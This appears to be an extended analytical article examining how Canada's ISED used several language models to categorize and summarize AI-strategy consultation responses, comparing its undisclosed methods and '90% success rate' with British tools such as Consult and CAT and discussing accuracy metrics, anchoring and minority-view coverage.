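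Both British tools therefore have people check the list of themes before the software applies it. With Consult, the officials running the consultation can add, edit or remove themes. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which used a consultation about disability benefits, the 125 reviewers could also mark a response "None of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered. If they had done so often, it would have suggested that the list was missing something important.

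The Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Reviewers read a random sample of responses and compare it with the themes the software proposes. The developers wrote a formula for how many responses reviewers must read to be about 95 percent confident that they haven't missed a main theme. CAT also searches separately for rare themes, called "golden insights". ISED's "manual human review at several stages" might have included checks like these, but the phrase could also describe a quick look through the list of themes.

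ISED's outside experts suggested drawing on the Task Force's work to look for what ISED called "meaningful minority opinions" among the responses. ISED did not explain how this would work or say outright that it took the suggestion. Perhaps the models would extract proposals from the 32 reports and then look for them in the public's answers. An idea that only 40 people had mentioned could then get attention because an expert had also raised it.

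Such a search would mostly find minority views that experts happened to share. It would help find an unusual plan for financing AI companies, since several Task Force members worked in that field, but would do little to find an actor's unusual idea about voice cloning, because the Task Force had nobody from the cultural sector. CAT avoids this bias by looking for rare themes in the responses themselves. But it still depends on language models, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that minority viewpoints are often under-represented in both the models' training text and their summaries.

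### Why use four models?

Consult's public record lists one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, asked why ISED needed four models "instead of one or two" (Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*). ISED has not explained why, but there are three likely reasons.

The government may have divided the work among several models, with one cleaning the text, another proposing themes, and a third assigning the labels, each chosen for its price or for how well it handled French. This can save money, but it doesn't protect against mistakes, because an error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

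ISED may instead have had several models label the same response and kept the majority's label. CAT does this, assigning a theme to a response only if most of its models agree. Or ISED may have used one model to check another and had a person decide the cases where they differed. This second method can show reviewers which responses to read first, whereas majority voting labels most responses without human review.

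The case for voting rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that three models each have to decide whether a response mentions water use, that each is right 90 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With *p* as the accuracy of one model, the probability is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The vote is right 97.2 percent of the time. Across 64,600 such decisions, errors would fall from about 6,500 to about 1,800.

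Adding a fourth model would leave the result at 97.2 percent if a coin toss settled the two-to-two ties. It would be more useful to have a person settle them. Ties would make up about 5 percent of decisions, or roughly 3,100 out of 64,600, which a small team could read in a week or two.

The assumption that the models make errors independently is weak, because developers train them on much of the same text and the same sentences tend to confuse all of them. If someone wrote "Sure, let AI run the hospitals, what could possibly go wrong?", three models might all record support for AI in health care. If each model were right 90 percent of the time and all three always failed on the same responses, the vote would also be right 90 percent of the time. If half of each model's errors were on responses that all three got wrong and the other half were independent, the vote would be right about 94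 percent of the time.

The Department for Transport found that majority voting improved CAT's labeling, so shared errors did not cancel the gain. ISED could have seen a similar gain only if its models voted. Its stated success rate of at least 90 percent covers the whole pipeline, so it does not show how accurate any one model was or how often the four disagreed.

### Undisclosed prompts and criteria

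BetaKit objected in February that ISED had not said which prompts (the written instructions a model receives along with the text) or workflows it used. BetaKit still did not have this information when it published its own analysis of the responses in April. Attard-Frost listed more gaps, including how data flowed between the models, the criteria and thresholds for classification, and how people checked the output. Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a place in a consultation with thousands of respondents, but wrote that scientific peer reviewers would have "severely scrutinized" this method.

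Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results. "Identify the main theme of this response" would reduce the hospital answer to one point, while "list every theme in this response" would probably keep all three. A prompt that included ISED's eight pillars would push the themes towards those subjects. Anyone who saw the prompts could tell which approach ISED had taken. Outsiders can analyze the public dataset without the prompts, but if their results differ from ISED's, they can't tell why.

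ISED disclosed more than governments often do. It named the developers of its models and admitted using their output. Scassa wrote that it would "frankly be astonishing" if officials had not already used such tools on other consultations, probably without telling anyone. She also warned that describing a technological method can make results seem more objective than they are. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in federal consultations on digital policy in 2018, told BetaKit she wasn't surprised by the level of detail, because such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". That is a fair defence of a short summary, but it doesn't explain why ISED couldn't put the prompts in an annex or a separate file.

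The British government had already published this kind of information about Consult before ISED's consultation opened. DSIT's record for the tool describes each step, identifies the model and the version of the interface used to reach it, and lists the risks, including that specialist terms might confuse the model. It also states that the developers format the data but do not change what people wrote, whereas ISED's word "cleaning" leaves unclear whether the wording of responses was changed. The code is open source, and since the pipeline is essentially a chain of prompts, outsiders can examine how it works. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes Consult as still in testing on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027.

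British officials have more reason than ISED to document their tool, because they intend to use it on hundreds of consultations. ISED had a strategy to deliver and may have seen its pipeline as a one-time project, although it called the workflow "scalable".

Canada has begun to build a public register of the AI systems its federal government uses, but in its present form the register would not require ISED to disclose its pipeline's prompts or list of themes. The Treasury Board Secretariat released a trial version with 409 entries in November 2025. The entries cover such things as what a system does, who developed it and whether it uses personal data, according to Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She suggested adding whether and when people oversee a system, and making any published performance assessments easy to find. She also argued that departments should have to disclose the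 systematic use of generative AI to summarize material in administrative processes. Even with these changes, ISED would not have to disclose the prompts or themes. It could still publish both, since neither needs to contain anything that would identify a respondent.

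## What a 90 percent success rate shows

ISED published one measure of how well its pipeline worked, writing that human review ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents." If that means the pipeline put up to one response in ten in the wrong category, it miscategorized up to about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses. How good that is depends on how ISED measured it.

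The *Summary of Inputs* does not report who judged the labels, how many responses they checked or how they chose them. It also does not report whether a partly right label counted as a success, or whether the rate held in French and for every theme. A reader would need these details to interpret the success rate.

### Partly right labels

The success rate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose the pipeline gives the invented answer about hospitals, liability and water a single label, "use AI in health care". Reviewers will record a success if they check only whether that label makes sense, but a failure if they check whether the pipeline found every theme.

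The British evaluations of similar tools mostly use a score that gives partial credit. *Precision* is the share of assigned labels that are right, here one out of one. *Recall* is the share of the true themes that the software found, here one out of three. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.

A more lenient method scores each theme on the list as a separate yes-or-no decision. With 40 themes, the pipeline would get 95 percent for this answer even though it missed two of the three demands. It assigned one theme correctly and correctly left off 37, so 38 of its 40 decisions would count as right.

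ISED's sentence also leaves open whether 90 percent was a result or a target. If the team kept adjusting its prompts until reviewers approved 90 percent of a test sample, the rate on other responses would probably be lower, since some adjustments would suit only that sample. The Department for Transport acknowledged a similar risk in its tests of CAT. Checking fresh responses reduces this risk. When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on the disability benefits consultation, it had reviewers check another 3,400 responses after the consultation closed. The F1 score on those responses was 0.849, slightly better than the 0.816 in the main test.

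### The size of the check

Reviewers can check the labels on a random sample of the full set of responses, so the margin-of-error formula works here even though it doesn't work for the consultation's respondents. Suppose they drew 300 responses and found 270 labeled correctly. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 87 to 93 percent. Because the interval extends below 90 percent, this result would not justify a claim of "at least 90 percent". The pipeline would have to label about 279 of the 300 correctly for the whole interval to lie above 90 percent. If 2,700 of 3,000 responses were labeled correctly, the interval would narrow to about 89 to 91 percent.

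None of this holds if the reviewers picked responses that were quick to read. In an evaluation of Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the Incubator for AI recorded how long reviewers spent on each response. Responses they finished within five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 label changes, while those that took more than a minute averaged 138 words and 1.1 changes. Checking mostly short answers would have made the software look much better than it was.

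The pipeline could also do well overall but poorly in French. If 8 percent of responses were in French and it labeled only 70 percent of those correctly, it could still reach 90 percent overall by labeling just under 92 percent of the English ones correctly. A random check of 300 responses would include about 24 in French, too few to measure the French rate with any precision. The British results are little help here because, although CAT did well on a sample of answers from residents of Kharkiv, human translators had already put those answers into English.

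### Rare themes

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide to uncommon views. Suppose that 1 percent of ISED's responses, or 646, express a certain view. Suppose also that the pipeline finds 90 percent of them, but wrongly attributes the view to 2 percent of the other responses.

| | Express the view | Do not express it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline assigns the theme | 581 | 1,279 | 1,860 |
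| Pipeline does not assign it | 65 | 62,675 | 62,740 |
| Total | 646 | 63,954 | 64,600 |

The pipeline would report the view in 2.9 percent of responses, almost three times the true share. Fewer than a third of the responses it flagged would actually express the view. It would still be right about this theme for 98 percent of responses, but software that never assigned the theme would be right for 99 percent.

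An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the reported share. Call the true share *p*, the reported share *q*, recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. The reported share consists of the true cases the pipeline found plus the false ones it added, so *q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, the corrected share is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true 1 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction matters much less for common themes. With the same error rates, if a view appeared in 40 percent of responses, the pipeline would report 37.2 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

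The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the analyst thought the false positive rate was 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the estimate would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, and at 1.5 percent it would rise to 1.6 percent. Measuring a false positive rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point requires a random sample of about 3,000 responses. Recall is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about three responses that express the view.

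For a rare theme, it would be simpler to read every response the pipeline flagged. At a minute each, one person could read all 1,860 in 31 hours and discard those flagged wrongly. The 65 missed responses would still be harder to find. ISED wrote that its reviewers ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", but an overall success rate cannot show whether any views were missed.

### Uneven errors

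If recall and the false positive rate are the same for every theme, the reported shares will be somewhat off but the themes will stay in the right order. Errors that affect some people or subjects more than others can change the order.

Suppose 1,000 responses ask for tax credits, mostly in formal submissions, and another 1,000 ask for protection against job losses, mostly in personal ones. If recall is 90 percent for both demands, the pipeline finds 900 of each. If recall is 98 percent for tax credits and 82 percent for job protection, it finds 980 and 820. Average recall is still 90 percent, but tax credits look about 20 percent more popular. Reviewers won't find this problem by checking more responses unless they score formal and personal submissions separately. In December 2025, Teresa Scassa warned Karadeglija about this kind of error, in which software handles formal and passionate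 submissions differently.

The British teams checked whether their tools made more errors on some groups' answers than on others, and found little difference. In the disability benefits consultation, Consult scored 0.819 on answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on answers from those who did not. The Department for Transport analyzed CAT's scores on 3,612 answers and found that age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language together explained almost none of the variation. However, these answers came from people recruited through a paid online panel, who probably write more alike than ISED's respondents did. The department also cited a 2025 study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, which found that language models' errors did vary with the characteristics of the people interviewed, though in no consistent direction.

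Neither team compared formal answers with emotional ones. The closest evidence is the Incubator for AI's separate test on responses from a campaign against disability benefit cuts. One of its three questions asked how losing the benefit would affect the person's life. Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other, so people found these answers hard to label too. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. Because the score nearly doubled between rounds, it is weak evidence of how well the tool handles such answers, although the Incubator called the results encouraging.

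Errors also vary by subject. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found that the best models were about as reliable overall as experienced human coders, but every model tested did worse on physical safety, discrimination and income needs. It concluded that overall accuracy was not enough to decide whether to use a model, and that people should check the weaker themes more closely. Bias and job losses, two of the main worries in ISED's results, are close to discrimination and income needs.

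Another common error is choosing too broad a category. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), ChatGPT models sorted summaries of legal cases into policy areas. Without enough guidance, they favoured the most general category, and they chose "Law and Crime" more often than human coders did. In ISED's consultation, a model could have put many specific demands under a label such as "responsible AI".

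In the Scottish evaluation, one such error changed which theme ranked first on the second question. Consult assigned its most common theme to 318 responses and the runner-up to 277. After the reviewers' corrections, Consult's top theme had 250 responses and the runner-up had 329. More than half of the labels the reviewers removed on that question were for Consult's top theme.

### How often people agree with each other

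Because no answer key exists for what a response means, researchers who label text by hand often have two people label the same responses separately and then measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement can look impressive when a theme is uncommon. If two people each assigned a theme to a random 10 percent of responses, they would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because both had left it off. A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

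κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agreed on 92 percent of responses, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the Department for Transport's tests, people agreed with each other on 92 percent of yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually describe as moderate. The department recommends reporting both numbers because kappa can be unduly low when most themes are absent from most responses.

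How often people agree with each other is a fairer benchmark than perfection. If two people who know the subject choose identical themes for only 65 percent of responses, it makes little sense to demand that software match one of them 90 percent of the time. Human labelers also make mistakes. In an early test of Consult, DSIT found that they had skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 cases out of 1,200.

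But software that disagrees with people as often as they disagree with each other may be worse than a team of people. Reviewers have different habits, which partly cancel out when a team divides the work. A model that applies a theme incorrectly can repeat the mistake across all 64,600 responses.

### Results for comparable tools

The table shows how the two British tools did. "Exact" means both sides chose the same set of themes for a response, and "decisions" are yes-or-no judgments about single themes.

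| Test | How people judged the labels | Software against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, early test on 200 responses to each of three questions (DSIT) | Two advisers and a supervisor chose themes | 62% exact, against the supervisor | 70–73% against the supervisor; 62% between advisers |
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures (Incubator for AI) | Reviewers corrected Consult's labels | F1 0.76; 60% exact | F1 0.81; 62% exact, from an earlier test |
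| Consult, water industry review (UK government) | Two groups of experts | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74; 55% agreement |
| Consult, disability benefits (Incubator for AI) | Reviewers corrected Consult's labels | F1 0.816; 73% exact | F1 0.710; 65% exact |
| CAT, 11 questions (Department for Transport) | People labeled without seeing CAT's output | F1 0.75; 93% of decisions | 92% of decisions, on a similar set of questions |
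| CAT, seven questions in live use (Department for Transport) | Researchers corrected CAT's labels | F1 0.93; 98% of decisions | 91% of decisions, on one question |

In two tests, CAT scored 0.75 when people labeled the responses independently and 0.93 when they started from CAT's labels. The questions also differed, so the test design may not explain the whole gap, but people who see a proposed answer tend to stay close to it (anchoring bias). ISED said its reviewers "validated and refined" the AI's work, which sounds more like correction than independent labeling.

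Anchoring also complicates the claim that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. In the disability benefits test, every reviewer started from Consult's labels, and two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft. If two reviewers each independently leave 73 percent of responses unchanged, they will both leave the same response unchanged only 53 percent of the time. They can match on the rest only by making identical changes. Agreement of 65 percent between reviewers therefore doesn't prove that Consult labels better than a person.

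The UK government's announcement about the water review made a similar comparison look even better. It said Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult's lead there is much smaller.

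The skill of the human labelers matters too. CAT did about as well as people on the eight questions labeled by online crowdworkers. On a question that two of the department's own researchers labeled independently, the researchers' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for CAT. That comparison covered only 50 responses, but it is the evaluation's closest test of the software against trained staff working without its help.

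ISED's 90 percent is far above every exact-match result in the table, so ISED probably measured something easier than exact matches. Its reviewers may have approved labels they were shown, or the pipeline may have assigned just one broad intent to each response. If ISED counted yes-or-no decisions, its result might be no better than that of CAT, which scored 93 percent on that measure and had an F1 score of 0.75.

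Even so, labeling of that quality can be good enough for a general summary. In the Scottish evaluation, correcting the labels changed a theme's rank by about one place or less on average, although on two questions one theme moved five places. The Department for Transport's internal guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, partly because people make labeling errors too. ISED published no percentages for its themes, so ordinary labeling errors would probably not have changed which large themes it reported. They could more easily have affected the order of themes of similar size and whether a small theme appeared.

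### What a ministry should publish

Attard-Frost's *BetaKit* article named "independent verifiability" as one of the standards for trustworthy analysis of this kind. For a success rate, that would require a ministry to publish:

- the instructions it gave the reviewers, and whether they saw the software's labels before choosing their own;
- the number of responses they checked, how it selected them, and whether it had already used them to adjust the prompts;
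- the scoring rule, with both the exact-match rate and a score that gives partial credit;
- recall, precision and the false positive rate for each theme, with the number of responses behind each figure;
- separate results for English and French, for individuals and organizations, and for short and long answers;
- the rate at which two people agreed when they labeled the same responses independently;
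- the full list of themes and the labels assigned to each response in the public data file, so that anyone could draw 300 at random and repeat the check.

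## Turning the sorted answers into a summary

After sorting the responses, ISED summarized the public's answers in three pages of the *Summary of Inputs*, or one page for every 21,500 responses. Even if every label was correct, a summary that short leaves out almost everything people wrote, so its content depends heavily on who or what chose the material and worded it.

### Text from the models

ISED used the pipeline's output in drafting the report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly". It said it did so because the pipeline could produce "high-level, public language summaries of the inputs." It did not mark which sentences came from that output. Attard-Frost objected that readers can't tell how much of the text came from a model, which parts did, or how reviewers verified it.

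The paragraph with this disclosure appears twice in a row on page 16, once with "because of" and once with "due to". Somebody probably reworded it and forgot to delete the old version. The report also has "that that", "will be will be" and "Price Edward Island". People make mistakes like these far more often than language models do, which suggests that people at least edited those passages. The mistakes also suggest that nobody proofread the final text closely. A fluent sentence that the responses don't support is much harder to spot than a doubled word, so any in the report could have been missed too.

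ISED did not explain what input the models received to write the summary. They may have worked from a table of themes with the number of responses under each, which would have distinguished a theme with 4,000 responses from one with 40. Or they may have summarized the responses in batches and then merged the batch summaries, which tends to lose the numbers. If 30 out of 100 people in one batch and 3 out of 100 in another ask for audits, both batch summaries may read "respondents called for audits". A model given only those summaries would have no record that ten times as many people asked for audits in the first batch.

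ISED said its use of AI followed Treasury Board guidance. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, public servants who disclose their use of a tool should at least name the system and version. The guide also suggests that someone who summarizes articles for a newsletter state how much of the final summary came from the tool. The current page dates from August 2026, so ISED may have worked from different wording. ISED named the four models it used but gave versions for only two, and it did not estimate how much of the text they generated.

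### Quantities without numbers

ISED often described how common or how strong an opinion was, but always in words.

| ISED's wording | What it described |
|---|---|
| "strongly emphasized" | The need to attract, retain and develop AI talent |
| "concerns were widespread" | Premature deployment and overhyped technologies |
| "Many warned" | An AI bubble |
| "Many expressed strong skepticism" | Generative AI |
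| "a major concern for many" | The environmental effects of AI infrastructure |
| "a clear view" | Basic AI literacy for everyone and advanced training for specialists |
| "Opinion was clear" | Support for growing Canadian AI companies |
| "general consensus" | Public trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance |

BetaKit found no counts for these findings. It wasn't clear, for example, who had "strongly emphasized" AI talent or how many people did. In many other places, ISED wrote only that "respondents" wanted something, which could mean 20 people or 8,000.

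Readers also don't know what total "many" is a share of. The average question drew about 2,500 responses, while 11,300 people took part in the consultation. If 500 people raised a point under one question, they would be about 20 percent of those who answered it but only 4 percent of all respondents. "Many" might fairly describe 20 percent, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean a share of all respondents.

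ISED's sentence about the AI bubble shows what a count would add. It reported that many respondents warned of a bubble and argued for putting sovereignty, education and social safety nets ahead of global dominance. With invented figures, and leaving out sovereignty for brevity, the sentence could have read:

Of the 3,100 people who answered at least one question about scaling companies, 870 (28 percent) warned of an AI bubble, 410 (13 percent) put education or social safety nets ahead of global dominance, and 190 made both points.

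This version is only slightly longer, and it separates two opinions that ISED's wording attributes to the same people. In the invented example, only about a fifth of those who warned of a bubble also wanted education or safety nets to come first.

Percentages reflect errors in the labels, and readers might mistake the figures for poll results. But a phrase like "general consensus" can also sound like a finding about Canadians in general, and readers can't check it.

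One compromise is to define words such as "many" and "some" as ranges of percentages. The Scottish Government's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill*, an analysis of 180 consultation responses, defines "many" as 41 to 74 percent of respondents, "some" as 11 to 40 percent and "few" as 10 percent or less. These ranges are wide enough that a fair number of labeling errors can occur without changing which word applies. Another Scottish Government report defines "many" as more than half and "some" as roughly a quarter to a half. A view held by 45 percent of respondents would be "many" in the first report and "some" in the second, so readers need each report's definitions to interpret the words.

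Other Scottish analyses tell readers how often each theme came up, or at least list the themes in order of frequency. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Languages Bill* includes a table of how often analysts applied each tag to the answers on Gaelic-medium education, with 326 uses for "Widespread use and promotion" and 34 for "Multilingualism". For the Scottish Government's *Scotland's draft Climate Change Plan 2026-2040*, researchers read every open-text response in full and listed the main themes under each question from most to least common. They also disclosed that they had left responses denying climate change out of the thematic analysis.

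### From strict regulation to certification

Scassa found that the treatment of regulation in ISED's report grew weaker towards the end. The table shows the wording in each part of the report. It also includes the wording from ISED's web page on the results, which she did not discuss.

| Where | Wording on regulation |
|---|---|
| Introduction, page 4 | "risk-based regulation"; "liability laws" |
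| The public's answers, pages 7 to 9 | "meaningful regulation"; "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance"; "strict liability laws"; concern about "lack of regulation and accountability" |
| Conclusion, page 15 | "regulatory clarity"; streamlined regulatory frameworks; certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programs; "strict liability laws" |
| Results web page | "clear regulations"; "Enforce compliance"; "strict liability" |

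Scassa wrote that the conclusion mentions only regulatory clarity and streamlined frameworks, neither of which is really about new regulation. She accepted that certification, audits and literacy programs have a place in regulating AI, but she considered them "basically soft-law and self-regulation" if there is no framework for accountability and oversight, because companies could then decide how far to comply. She called the result "a rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading".

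She overlooked strict liability laws, which ISED listed in the conclusion among the security measures that participants wanted. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if nobody can prove that the company was careless, so it is not soft law. However, ISED described these laws as a way "to protect critical assets", which sounds narrower than the aim on page 9 of safeguarding Canadian interests. A reader of that phrase wouldn't necessarily think of a patient whose scan an AI system had misread.

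The rest of her reading is correct. ISED's section on safe AI and public trust lists demands for certification, audits and literacy on the same page as demands for strict regulation and penalties, but only the first set appears in the conclusion. The conclusion also omits the "strong skepticism toward generative AI" that many respondents expressed. Lack of space doesn't explain why the demand for enforcement was left out, because ISED included it on its web page, which is much shorter than the report.

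The "general consensus" is also hard to trace. On page 8, ISED wrote, "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance," without attributing this to respondents. Seven pages later, it presented nearly the same statement as something participants generally agreed on, but gave no evidence in between of how many had said so.

ISED may not have meant to soften anything. The conclusion covers both the public and the Task Force, and whoever wrote it may have looked for points they shared. ISED's account of the Task Force reports includes independent audits and AI literacy but not penalties. A rule of including only shared points would have let 28 advisers keep a demand out of the conclusion by not making it themselves. But ISED can't have applied that rule consistently, because the conclusion includes strict liability, which ISED's account of the Task Force reports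 doesn't mention either.

### Agreement and division

Attard-Frost made a broader charge, that the summary "flattens nuance and political complexity into a false consensus." In some places ISED reported calls for robust regulation, and in others calls for fast adoption and rapid growth. It did not explain how often each came up or how it would choose between them. One phrase Attard-Frost quoted, about streamlining regulation to speed up infrastructure, comes from ISED's account of the Task Force reports, so part of this conflict is between the experts and the public. Michael Geist made a similar charge about ISED's summary of those reports.

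ISED acknowledged disagreement among the public. It wrote that stakeholders were "divided" between optimism and skepticism, and followed its list of supports for AI companies with the words "skepticism runs deep." Pixel Envy called the passage about division "entirely accurate" but complained that it makes the two sides' arguments seem similar in weight. That impression may be roughly right, since BetaKit later found that nearly equal shares of the responses mentioned economic benefits and economic harms.

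In other passages, the wording hides disagreement. ISED wrote that "many advocated aggressive investment in talent and infrastructure" but that "they stressed" the need for ethical standards and academic independence. The word "they" attributes both opinions to the same people. Some respondents surely held both, but others may have wanted the investment without conditions, or no investment at all. If 50 people want a data centre built quickly and 50 want none, the sentence "Respondents want sustainable data centres" may not describe any of them.

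The conclusion doesn't mention division. It begins with respondents and stakeholders emphasizing "the need for a balanced approach", and near the end ISED cautioned that its statements were summaries "not relaying a granular view of the consultations themselves." That caveat reasonably excuses the missing detail, but it doesn't justify the word "consensus". Consensus is a claim about how many people agreed, so it needs more evidence than a statement that some respondents wanted audits.

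### Minority views in model-written summaries

Researchers have tested whether language models leave out less common opinions when they summarize public comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the study closest to ISED's task. It collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, health care and tipping. Five language models turned these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated one summary on how well it represented that opinion and on how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was.

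The researchers used most of these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had 18 language models summarize the opinions and scored the summaries. To find minority opinions, they used software that picks out answers unlike the others on the same subject. Across the ten questions, the summaries scored about 0.036 lower for representing these answers than for representing the rest. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only about 0.001, so group size did not explain the gap.

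They also collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. This group overlapped by less than 10 percent with the people the software had picked out.

These gaps are consistent but small. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were about 0.07 apart in their overall scores. DeliberationJudge's scores also match people's ratings only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, although the general-purpose models that the researchers tried as judges did much worse. A lower score also isn't always unfair. One unusual answer came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and few people would expect a short summary to include that.

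The result probably applies to ISED's pipeline in direction, but not in size. ISED used some version of Gemini Flash, and the study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not test ISED's other three models, but the gap was similar for all 18 models tested, from 0.031 to 0.040. The study's models summarized raw opinions in one step, whereas ISED sorted the responses first and had people revise the output, which could have made the gap smaller or larger. Scale also limits the comparison, because the models' scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, while the average question in ISED's consultation drew about 2,500 responses.

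The study did not include human-written summaries, so it can't show that officials would have done better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) made that comparison, using nine older models and six collections of social media posts, reviews and transcripts. It defined a fair summary as one that does not under-represent any group's perspective. Both the models' summaries and the human-written ones did poorly by that standard.

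One possible remedy is to have the model estimate how common each opinion is before writing the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions but is less reliable with smaller ones, which may get the frequencies wrong. Most of ISED's models were small, but because ISED had already labeled every response, it could have counted the labels with ordinary software and given the models the totals.

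None of this research explains why the report's conclusion leaves out the calls for strict regulation. The body of the report includes them, and ISED attributed them to "many" respondents, so they were not a minority view that the models overlooked.

*DOCKET* (2026) points to a different weakness. It tested whether models could write comments on proposed US regulations from the standpoint of groups such as labour unions, law firms and individuals. About 60 percent of the models' points were procedural, and fewer than 1 percent drew on personal experience. In real comments, 16 percent of the points were procedural. Inventing comments is a different task from summarizing them, so this is weak evidence about ISED's pipeline. Still, ISED's three pages on the public's answers are full of frameworks, standards and national strategies, but contain no personal stories or quotations from respondents.

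### Earlier consultation reports

Government reports were this vague about quantities long before language models. ISED's *What We Heard* covers its 2023 consultation with 92 groups and individuals on a voluntary code of practice for generative AI. ISED did not report using AI to analyze their views, but its report is just as vague. It uses "some", "many" and "a number of stakeholders" throughout, even though the views of 92 participants would have been easy to count.

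The 2023 report explains disagreements better than the 2026 report does. Under transparency, for example, some participants wanted developers to disclose their training data and methods and to show vetted researchers how their systems worked. Others replied that this could reveal intellectual property or expose developers to lawsuits. The report also lists the participants at the end. The 2026 report says that supporters expect growth and critics expect harm, but includes little about the arguments between them. However, the 2023 consultation was easier to summarize because it dealt with a single code, and most of the participants were organizations or experts, who had likely worked out their positions in advance.

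The Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* covers a 2024 consultation by the Treasury Board Secretariat that drew 283 online submissions. The secretariat used Microsoft Copilot to help synthesize the submissions and draft the report, so the report can't serve as an AI-free comparison. It also gives no counts for its themes. Many of its recommendations begin "The GC should", and it is unclear whether these are the views of respondents or of the Government of Canada.

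But the secretariat's report has a full section on where the government should not use AI, including sentencing and parole, mass surveillance, and hiring and firing, with respondents' reasons for each. The secretariat had asked about this directly, while ISED had not. Firm objections can evidently make it into a report that a language model helped write, at least when the consultation asks for them.

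AI doesn't explain the missing counts, since all three reports lack them. It may have contributed to the thin treatment of disagreement, but a single older report on a much smaller consultation is not enough to show that. An analysis that uses a language model can also provide more detail. Three months after ISED released its results, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, described a pipeline that they had used on 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. It assigned 15,368 topic labels and supported them with 20,951 word-for-word quotations. Users can click through from an overview of the topics to the paragraph behind each label. Readers can use the quotations to judge the labels, though a quotation doesn't prove that its label is right.

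Carole Piovesan, the lawyer who wasn't surprised by how little detail ISED gave, told BetaKit that reports like this are meant to give "a flavour" of both the policy direction and the discussion. That is close to Scassa's complaint, because a department that also uses a report to signal its policy direction has a reason to favour the answers that fit. BetaKit had noted in February that ISED's main findings echoed what Solomon and Carney were advocating before the consultation, including sovereign infrastructure and a move from pilot projects to real use. Respondents may simply have agreed with them, and ISED's questions had covered those subjects.

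One person could test the models' influence directly by reading every response to the three questions on safety and public trust and writing a one-page summary without using AI. If those questions drew an average number of responses, there would be about 7,500, which would take about three weeks to read at a minute each. Anyone could then compare that summary with ISED's and check whether penalties and strict regulation made it into the final paragraph.

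## Comparing the summary with the 32 task force reports

ISED's summary is much easier to check against the Task Force reports than against the public's answers, because the reports total 348 pages, which one person could read in under 12 hours at two minutes a page, and each has a named author. ISED condensed them into about three and a half pages. It said it analyzed them with "the same approach" it used on the public's answers, but did not explain how a pipeline built for survey answers handled documents that average 11 pages.

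### Geist's comparison

In *An Illusion of Consensus* (February 2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared ISED's summary with AI summaries of his own. He uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He concluded that ISED had consistently softened the experts' advice into "government-speak".

Geist's first example was the experts' diagnosis that Canada is good at AI research and at training people but fails to turn research into products, large companies and everyday use. He wrote that ISED instead presented every pillar as a parallel priority. That is a fair description of the summary's structure. ISED did write about bridging the gap between research and its use under four of the eight headings, but it never said that the experts considered this the main problem.

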